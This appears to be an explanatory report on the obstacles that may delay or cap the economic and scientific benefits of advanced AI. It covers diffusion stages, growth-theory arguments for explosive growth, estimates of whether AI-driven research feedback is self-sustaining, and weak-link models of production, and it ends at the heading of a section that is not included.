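# Obstacles to the rapid realisation of benefits from advanced AI

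## How a capable AI system turns into a benefit, and what can delay it

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence able to do most cognitive work at or above the level of skilled people. A laboratory can have such a system years before a hospital or a building firm benefits from it, and some of the possible benefits may never reach anyone. Many people who expect advanced AI soon also expect large benefits soon afterwards, such as much faster economic growth and cures for common diseases, but several obstacles can delay or reduce these benefits. AI may still fail at part of the work, and people have to check what it produces. Developers or governments may pause for safety, or race each other and waste part of the gain. Firms change slowly, and permits and construction take time.

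Some economists and AI researchers build models in which advanced AI transforms output or science within years. Others expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Hardly anyone on either side equates a capability with a benefit. The two sides disagree about how long it takes to get from one to the other, and whether better AI can shorten that time.

### Four stages

The most discussed account of those steps comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside commentary on the essay, lists four steps. Inventions, such as new ways of training models, come first, followed by products that put AI to practical use. Individuals and firms then choose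 to use the products, and finally processes, organisations, laws and norms change around them. Narayanan's labels for the steps vary between talks, so this report uses invention, product, early use and reorganisation. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, professions and households, covers the last two.

For a language model that can write software, the invention is the model itself, a system that learns from vast amounts of text. Researchers grade it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A high score shows that the model can solve problems of that sort, but not that anybody can use it for a job. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pointed out that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

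Next, somebody has to build the model into a product, in this case a code editor. The difficulty at this stage is reliability. People expect software to do the same thing every time they press the same button, as Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly, but language models do not behave like that. Developers are still working out how to build dependable products with them. Getting nine tasks in ten right is impressive on a benchmark but not good enough for a payroll program, which has to pay every employee.

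Early users then make simple apps for themselves and learn by trial what the tool does well and where it goes wrong. Narayanan often illustrates how slow this is with a figure from 2025. About a year after OpenAI first released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically. The low use was therefore partly due to a badly designed menu, which one product release fixed, and not only to users learning slowly.

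Reorganisation takes the longest. Today a company typically buys a large software package and changes its procedures to fit, because custom software costs too much. Narayanan argues that if a model could produce a complex business system from a description, selling the same package to thousands of clients would make no sense. Developers would sit down with each client, or each team, and generate what it needs on the spot. Contracts and jobs would have to change, and somebody would have to settle who is responsible when a one-off program breaks. Narayanan expects this to take decades, largely regardless of how fast models improve.

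Software is also where the evidence is furthest along. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI brought large gains in coding tasks, but across four major app marketplaces they found only a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this sort of result by arguing that much knowledge work consists of deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, and that AI compresses only the second stage. They add that better capabilities alone will not overcome the resistance in the other two. This last claim is a forecast, and app marketplace data from the first years of coding tools are equally consistent with a slow start and a permanent limit.

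The stages do not run in strict order, either. When a system has to be used in order to improve, delays in using it also slow invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from reading the internet and now has to learn by doing. He treats self-driving, which took decades, as the model case. Each improvement needed experience on real roads, and cars could only drive on more roads once they had improved.

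### What counts as a benefit

The easiest benefit to count is output, the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. National statisticians publish it as real GDP. It is a decent first measure because extra output pays for most other things people want from AI.

GDP also leaves out a good deal. Suppose a model helps chemists find a cheap pill that gives people with heart failure two more healthy years. GDP includes what patients and insurers pay for the pill and any paid work the patients do in the extra time, but not the value of the extra years themselves. If the pill replaces an expensive operation, spending on heart disease may even fall. A benefit therefore has to mean measured output plus the welfare it misses, such as longer life, less pain and free time, minus any accompanying harm.

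Spending on AI can also raise GDP before it brings any benefit. A data centre adds to GDP in the year a company builds it (apart from the imported parts), even if its chips never do anything useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes a sharp climb in data-centre investment while most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Years may pass between building capacity and benefiting from it.

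### Delay, cap, diversion and destruction

Obstacles can affect the gains from advanced AI in different ways. An obstacle can delay a gain, so that everyone gets all of it but later, or cap it, so that part of it never comes. It can also divert the gain to uses that leave people no better off, or destroy it altogether, as a war or a catastrophic AI failure might.

To see why the difference matters, suppose that an economy would produce 100 units every year without AI. With AI, the yearly gain rises evenly to 20 units and then stays there. The table compares reaching the full gain in year 10, reaching it in year 20, and levelling off at only 10 units in year 10.

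| Path of the gain | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gain by year 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| Full gain delayed to year 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 200 |
| Gain capped at half, from year 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 150 |

Each total is the area under a line. On the fast path, the gain rises evenly for ten years, averaging 10 units a year, and then stays at 20 units a year for another ten, for a total of 300. The delayed path averages 10 units a year over the whole twenty years, for a total of 200. The delay therefore loses 100 units, or one full year of baseline output, with no further loss after year 20. The cap loses 150 units, or a year and a half of output, by year 20, and another 10 units each year it lasts. By year 30 its loss has reached two and a half years of output. These figures are not discounted. Discounting, which gives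 later gains less weight, would shrink both losses, but it would shrink the cap's by a larger proportion because more of that loss comes late.

The delayed and capped rows are identical up to year 10. In year 8, an economist would see a gain of 8 units, growing by one unit a year, and could not tell from the output figures whether the rest of the gain was still to come. To tell, the economist would need to know what is keeping the gain small.

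Diversion is harder to spot because economic totals may look fine. Narayanan and Kapoor give legal services and scientific research as fields where competition is so strong that AI mostly fuels an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file four times as many documents and the judge reaches the same verdict, the lawyers are far more productive by page count, but nobody outside the case has gained. The national accounts could still show an increase of about 300 units if half of the fast path's gain went into contests like this, but people would be better off by only 150.

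A catastrophe could leave the economy worse off than if AI had never arrived. If one in year 10 wiped out the gain from AI and also took 20 units a year off the baseline, the economy would gain 100 units in the first decade and lose 200 in the second. This possibility is why some people want to delay AI on purpose. But delay can do permanent harm even if output catches up with the faster path by year 20, because a person may die in year 12 of a disease that a year-20 drug would have cured.

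### Slower progress and slower use

Some obstacles, such as a shortage of chips or a pause in training, slow AI progress itself. Narayanan also lists herding, the habit among researchers of crowding around the same ideas. Other obstacles slow the use of existing systems, because staff need time to learn and regulators need time to approve. Verification cost, the time, skill and money needed to establish that an AI system's work is correct and safe to use, mostly slows use. A few obstacles slow both progress and use. Residual misalignment, the part of a system's behaviour that still departs from what its developers or users intend after training, may lead a developer to hold a model back, and it gives users a reason to check the work of the models they do get.

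The distinction determines which benefits an obstacle delays. Suppose hospitals will need fifteen years to reorganise around a diagnostic model that exists today. A one-year pause in training new models would not make them finish any later, and would delay only the benefits that need the next model. Likewise, doubling the speed of research would do little for those hospitals unless the newer models also helped them to reorganise.

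Whether newer models would help in that way is a main point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They apply this even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. "There are so many things that have to go right," Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. Yet he and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This is a large concession because many of the people they disagree with expect recursive self-improvement to happen.

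Obstacles to use also differ in how predictable they are. Individual habits change slowly but fairly steadily. Institutional friction, the delay caused by the rules, habits, incentives and structures of firms, professions and governments, is much less regular. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Nobody could have predicted from the better equipment available how long the old system would last.

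### Capability and productivity in late 2026

AI capability has advanced quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon and expresses it as the time a skilled person would need for the task. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Carollo and colleagues cite METR's work. They also cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. None of this amounts to advanced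 AI in the sense given at the start. The time horizon concerns mainly software tasks, and when a model succeeds only half the time, someone still has to check which attempts succeeded.

Productivity has moved much less. Economists measure it most simply as output per hour worked. They also use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it does not rise merely because a company has bought more machines. AI has clearly raised productivity in individual tasks. The Decoder's research review, *Frontier Radar #2*, cites several studies, including one in which customer-service agents using AI resolved about 14 to 15% more issues an hour. For the United States as a whole, Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far. Growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

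One likely reason is that most firms are still near the beginning of the last stage. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that, according to executives, most companies have given their workers AI tools but have not figured out what to do next. Mismeasurement may also play a part. *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, introduces a working paper on whether AI's effects show up in official figures and, if not, whether the statistics are at fault.

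Not everyone agrees that there is still a puzzle. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, used to say that gains in individual tasks had not reached the aggregate numbers. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote that they were starting to. For now, the Federal Reserve economists have the stronger case, because the pickup began before firms were using the technology. At least its early part must have another cause, though AI could be adding to it by now. Even if Imas is right, the numbers cover less than four years since the launch of ChatGPT, and the table above shows no difference between a delayed gain and a capped one at that point.

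## The argument for a fast transition

People who expect a fast transition know that measured productivity has moved little. Their case comes from growth theory, and it has four premises:

1. Advanced AI can replace human labour in nearly all tasks.
2. Investment can multiply AI labour, as it cannot multiply human labour.
3. More research labour yields more ideas.
4. Better ideas yield more AI labour, for example by making the same AI cheaper to run.

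The extra AI labour can then do more research, so the process may speed itself up.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) connects this argument to economic history. For thousands of years, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth slowly accelerated. It stopped accelerating when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI can do people's work, a richer economy can add workers again, and it can build them much faster than people can raise children. However, the data on early growth are poor, and some economists credit institutions more than population for the acceleration.

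The first premise is close to the definition of advanced AI, so most of these models assume it. But the definition covers only cognitive work. For total output to rise fast, AI must also take over physical work, presumably with robots.

### Multiplying AI labour

Erdil and Besiroglu test the second premise on its own by leaving out technical progress. They suppose that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, using a best guess of 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, that comes to about $15,000 per worker. In their model, output then grows by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if the economy reinvests about a fifth of what it produces. Western countries have often saved that much.

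The result depends heavily on the guess about how much computation the brain does. If it does ten times as much, which is also a serious estimate, each worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything. Erdil and Besiroglu expect chip prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back down to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The $15,000 also leaves out the robot, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

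Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, project an even larger supply of AI labour in *From AGI to ASI* by extending recent trends. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, investment in computing hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying these together and rounding down, they find that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or ten billion-fold in a decade. But ten years of 2.5-fold growth would raise spending on hardware more than 9,000-fold, which the world economy could not pay for.

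Genewein and colleagues also calculate that, even without the growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running today's AI by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This is a reason to expect very cheap AI labour even if AI never speeds up AI research.

### What research buys

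Economists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people or machines, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas add to it. R is research input, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many new ideas.

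The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, doubling the stock of ideas also doubles the flow of new ones, so a team of constant size can sustain constant percentage growth. If β is 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. For any β above 0, steady growth needs ever more research, and productivity grows λ/β times as fast as research input. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for this ratio in the US economy, which means research input there has to grow by roughly 3% a year for total factor productivity to grow by 1%.

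Population size eventually limits R when the researchers are human, but AI researchers allow R to grow with investment and with A itself. This is why the same equation can predict steady growth for the past and explosive growth for the future.

*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay from the effective altruism community, warns, however, that researchers in that community have relied on the equation too much, partly because its main proponent shares their interest in AI. The essay offers another explanation for why research effort has had to grow. When a product becomes too hard to improve, firms may replace it with a new one, and the number of products may grow with the population. A larger research workforce could then be spread across more products without speeding up progress on each of them. If so, multiplying AI researchers might speed up progress less than the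 third premise suggests.

### The feedback condition

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so research capacity can grow only through better software. Let r be the number of times research capacity doubles when total research input to date doubles. If capacity rises in proportion to A, then r = λ/β.

At r = 0.7, each doubling of capacity requires 1/0.7, or about 1.43, doublings of cumulative research. Cumulative research therefore has to grow 2.7-fold each time, but the researchers are only twice as productive as they were for the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2.7/2, or 1.35, times as long as the one before. At r = 1.3, cumulative research has to grow only 1.7-fold, so each doubling takes about 15% less time than the one before. The table is based on an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

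| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to 32 times the capacity | Time to 1,024 times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 10 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 10 months | 6 months | 3.7 years | 5.4 years |

At r = 1.3, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into less than seven years, which mathematicians call a singularity. No physical process doubles infinitely many times, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions normally bend such growth curves into an S shape long before then. The finite total means only that the loop does not slow down by itself, so something outside it has to stop it.

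The calculation also assumes that r stays constant, although the easiest improvements may come first. It assumes that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ is 1), never wait for an experiment to finish, and use each improvement as soon as they find it. If humans still did an essential part of the research, the doublings would slow down even at r = 1.3.

Measured values of r do not establish whether it is above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates for software research, including 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. The ranges for most of these estimates include 1.

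### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to measure the whole loop. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to full automation. Instead, they ask whether AI progress would accelerate with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, and they call such an acceleration self-sustaining.

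In one model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates only if the product of three elasticities is greater than one: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability.

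They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and find that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

The best available figure is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it from Anthropic engineers' report that Claude made them four times as productive, and from a rise of 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to meet the 15% condition. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and faster engineering does not speed up the rest of research by the same amount. They conclude that the feedback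 is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Replacing the threefold figure with this one lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute spent on internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. Correcting for that would raise the threshold. In a note on the METR website, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

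A loop that doesn't meet the condition still adds to progress, but it needs growing inputs from elsewhere to keep up the pace. Two of those inputs, compute and staff, have grown very quickly so far.

Even a loop that passes the condition could fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe several bottlenecks:

- Human labour, if AI can do most of the research but still lacks the judgment to choose good directions.
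- Experiment compute. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, so a thousand extra AI researchers might mostly queue for chips.
- Training compute, because some better algorithms help only in very large training runs.
- Data, if much of what looks like better algorithms is really better training data.

They see none of these as overwhelming, but there is some direct evidence of diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about other research.

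Bottlenecks like these could produce a short spurt instead of an explosion. Suppose training has two steps, each using half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computation, training would still need half as much as before, and the spurt would end there.

More importantly for anyone waiting for benefits, AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, without getting much better at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Mathematics and software might then advance quickly while messier fields, such as much of medicine, barely speed up.

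### Efficiency and capability

The simple loop treats research capacity as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

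AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for the tasks it can do, but the research still has to wait for humans to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory has no more AI labour than before. Suppose its chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, who can do half of the tasks. When AI becomes able to do the other half, the same 1,000 have to cover twice as many tasks.

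To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in its tests. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. He estimates a return of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, and an explosion needs both to exceed 1. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this is not a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about it mattered more than all the other uncertainties combined.

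The efficiency figure could easily be wrong. One of the four estimates behind it counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs, and it puts progress at about a tenth of the rate in the other three. The capability figure also looks better than it is, because it is based on a set of test tasks treated as a record of how researchers spend their time. The model also leaves out one of the main bottlenecks, because it has no limit on experiment compute.

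### What the laboratories report

Better data from inside the laboratories would improve all these estimates. The data they have published is mostly self-reported, and it comes from companies that sell the models.

Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it tested Claude against human researchers on deciding what to do next in a project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic also divided its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to help with the ratings, and as Tadepalli points out, it published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the individual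 tasks.

None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Writing more code may not speed up research, and workers often misjudge how much a tool helps them. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, but a METR trial a year earlier had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain in productivity unless other parts of the research hold the work back.

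### From faster research to faster growth

Even an explosion in AI research would not raise living standards by itself. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. This is a problem for forecasts based on progress in AI laboratories, because the laboratories are automating their own research first.

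Erdil and Besiroglu therefore base their main argument on AI working across the whole economy. Suppose that doubling a country's machines, buildings and AI workers roughly doubles its output. Part of the extra output pays for research, which raises output further, so the total more than doubles and growth accelerates. With the research return of 0.32 given earlier, growth still accelerates as long as doubling these inputs raises output by at least about 60%. Growth can therefore accelerate even if output also depends somewhat on land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot easily multiply.

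They also consider partial automation. If AI made 90% of tasks almost free, and everyone moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise 100-fold under middling assumptions about how well one task can replace another. That is growth of about 30% a year if the rise takes 17 years, about 17% if it takes 30 years, and less than 5% if it takes a century, so whether the growth counts as explosive depends on how long the rise takes. The calculation also assumes practically unlimited AI labour. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti get much slower growth from simulations in which weak links hold output back.

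Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in this estimate, because it relies on extending the models far beyond the data that economists have tested them on. The estimate also covers more than seventy years, so it is of little use for judging the odds in the 2030s.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field helps researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research in every field. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so its result is consistent with the finding that today's loop is too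 weak. Bottlenecks do not change the outcome if automation of tasks advances fast enough, but the two sides disagree about whether it will.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario based on this reasoning is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading American laboratory in early 2027. The laboratory uses it to speed up research, and by around the end of that year has systems far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Dario Amodei has made a related but less extreme forecast that AI will compress decades of progress in biology into a few years.

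In February 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If everything in the scenario happened at this slower pace, the events it predicts for the end of 2027 would come around the middle of 2029.

That is a good result for such a specific forecast, but it tests the least controversial part of the scenario. Most of the acceleration comes in 2027, after AI has taken over the coding, and 2025 could have gone as predicted with hardly any feedback. The later part also depends on AI developing better research judgment than the best humans. Tadepalli's model leaves this out, so neither its 49% nor its two returns can confirm or refute it.

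In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction.

### Where the obstacles apply

Each family of obstacles weakens a different part of the argument.

| Obstacle | What it puts in doubt | How |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI cannot do | AI can replace labour in nearly all tasks | The remaining human work limits both output and research |
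| Residual misalignment and checking | AI can replace labour, and better ideas yield more AI labour | People have to check the work, and developers may not trust AI to run research |
| Deliberate delay | Better ideas yield more AI labour | Developers stop training or hold back finished models |
| Competition | More research labour yields more ideas | Rivals repeat each other's secret experiments, which lowers λ |
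| Reorganisation of firms | Firms will put the AI labour to use | Capable systems wait for new procedures and jobs |
| Laws and construction | Investment can multiply AI labour | Permits, power and building work limit the supply of chips in use |

The fifth row concerns an assumption that the four premises leave unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion is mainly directed at this assumption. An AI laboratory can avoid much of the delay because it can use its own new model the day it finishes training it, but it still needs customers to pay for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues expect even minor friction in deployment to slow revenue and therefore the growth of compute. Problems with construction can also slow compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months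 of 2026.

Even a small obstacle can matter if the loop is close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would prevent that acceleration. If the true return is 2, the same obstacle would have hardly any effect.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous. They point out that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and smugglers took the technology abroad anyway. This is good evidence that a country cannot easily keep a valuable technology to itself, but much weaker evidence that rules on domestic use would fail, because a medical regulator can delay a treatment without controlling what crosses the border.

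## Tasks that AI cannot yet do limit total output

The argument for a fast transition assumes AI that can do nearly all work. Until AI can, people have to do the remaining tasks, and these may slow production as a whole. A weak link is a task that production needs and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Economists often trace the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although the rest of the shuttle was working.

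In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) uses computers as his main example. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Inventions on that scale may have been needed just to keep growth from slowing down, and Jones thinks AI might only do the same, though he considers this a pessimistic view.

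### Why every task is essential

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the whole economy out of weak links. They are still revising it, and some of the figures changed a good deal between the January and March versions. For a finite list of tasks, their production function is:

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. Z covers everything else that affects productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines can therefore replace people completely within a task, even though one task is a poor replacement for another.

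If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative. As the amount of one task grows towards infinity, its term in the sum shrinks to zero and no longer limits output, but the terms for the other tasks don't change, so output stays finite. If the amount of one task falls to zero, its term becomes infinite and output falls to zero. In this sense, every task is essential. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and an infinite amount of any single task would make output infinite.

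At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as the one for average speed. Suppose a commuter covers half the distance on foot and half by bus, in traffic so bad that the bus moves at walking pace. Replacing the bus with a teleporter would double the commuter's average speed, but no faster replacement could raise it further, because the walk would still take just as long.

### What infinitely productive AI would add

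Now suppose AI makes some group of tasks infinitely productive, and that these tasks account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive economy, a group's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Infinite productivity removes the group's term, so the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Raising that to the power outside the brackets gives the gain:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

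| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| All cognitive work | One third | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. Their figure for cognitive work assumes that labour receives two thirds of GDP and that half of labour's share pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. They report a gain of 18%, but the formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, also gives 19%, but for half of all economic inputs. The formula would give 35% for that share.

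These are one-off gains, so their effect on annual growth depends on how long they take to arrive. A 19% gain over ten years would add nearly two percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling the American rate for that decade. Such an increase would be large by the standards of recent American history, though small compared with explosive growth.

The formula also holds the amount of every other task fixed, which effectively leaves the replaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it equally well, they would double the labour available for it. The same production function would then give a gain of about 48% at σ = 0.3 and 100% at σ = 0.5. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, and some never will, so the 19% is closer to an early gain than to an upper limit.

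This difference also explains part of the gap between these results and the 100-fold rise that Erdil and Besiroglu get from automating 90% of tasks. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives a tenfold gain. Moving all workers into the remaining 10% of tasks multiplies that gain by ten, to 100-fold.

### Baumol's cost disease

If AI did 95% of tasks for free, further progress would depend entirely on the other 5%. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused dementia patient at night. If people always have to do some of the work, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at that work. They set this rate at 0.5% a year in their model, so output would then take about 140 years to double.

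As machines make some things cheap, spending shifts towards things that still require human work, so the slowest-improving work makes up a growing share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. For example, a country could have nearly free films, software and legal advice, and spend most of its income on nurses and plumbers.

Nurses and plumbers would probably earn more, because scarce work is better paid. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more, since reading scans is only one part of the job. He expects AI to lower pay in jobs where it can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

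### How much past growth came from automation

To find out how much weak links have limited output in the past, Jones and Tonetti break down the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in American private business since 1950. In their model, firms hand a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving quickly, which the person would not have done.

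TFP grew by 1.2% a year over this period. Productivity as measured by labour alone (adjusted for labour's share of income) grew by 2.3% a year, but automation had concentrated the same workers on fewer tasks, which raises the figure even if nobody gets better at anything. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, at σ = 0.3. That leaves roughly −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of growth. A figure near zero is plausible, because a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to explain the 1.2% growth in TFP.

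Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines kept improving at this pace, but only on the tasks they already did in 1950. These tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. TFP growth would have been 87% lower.

The automation estimates are the least reliable part of this calculation. The economists considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used Deep Research, an OpenAI chatbot tool, instead. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimated how automated each one was in each decade. On average, the estimated automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

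Their own robustness table shows how much depends on these estimates. With the chatbot's automation rate, the lost growth is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. But if the true automation rate is half what the chatbot reported, the machines' lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the table gives no figure for lost growth. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the lead at 5 points or more and the lost growth at "essentially all". A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation. Part of the spread may come from different definitions, since the same model can give zero if only the moment of switching counts. Still, the 87% should carry little weight until somebody measures automation another way.

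### Two simulations of the future

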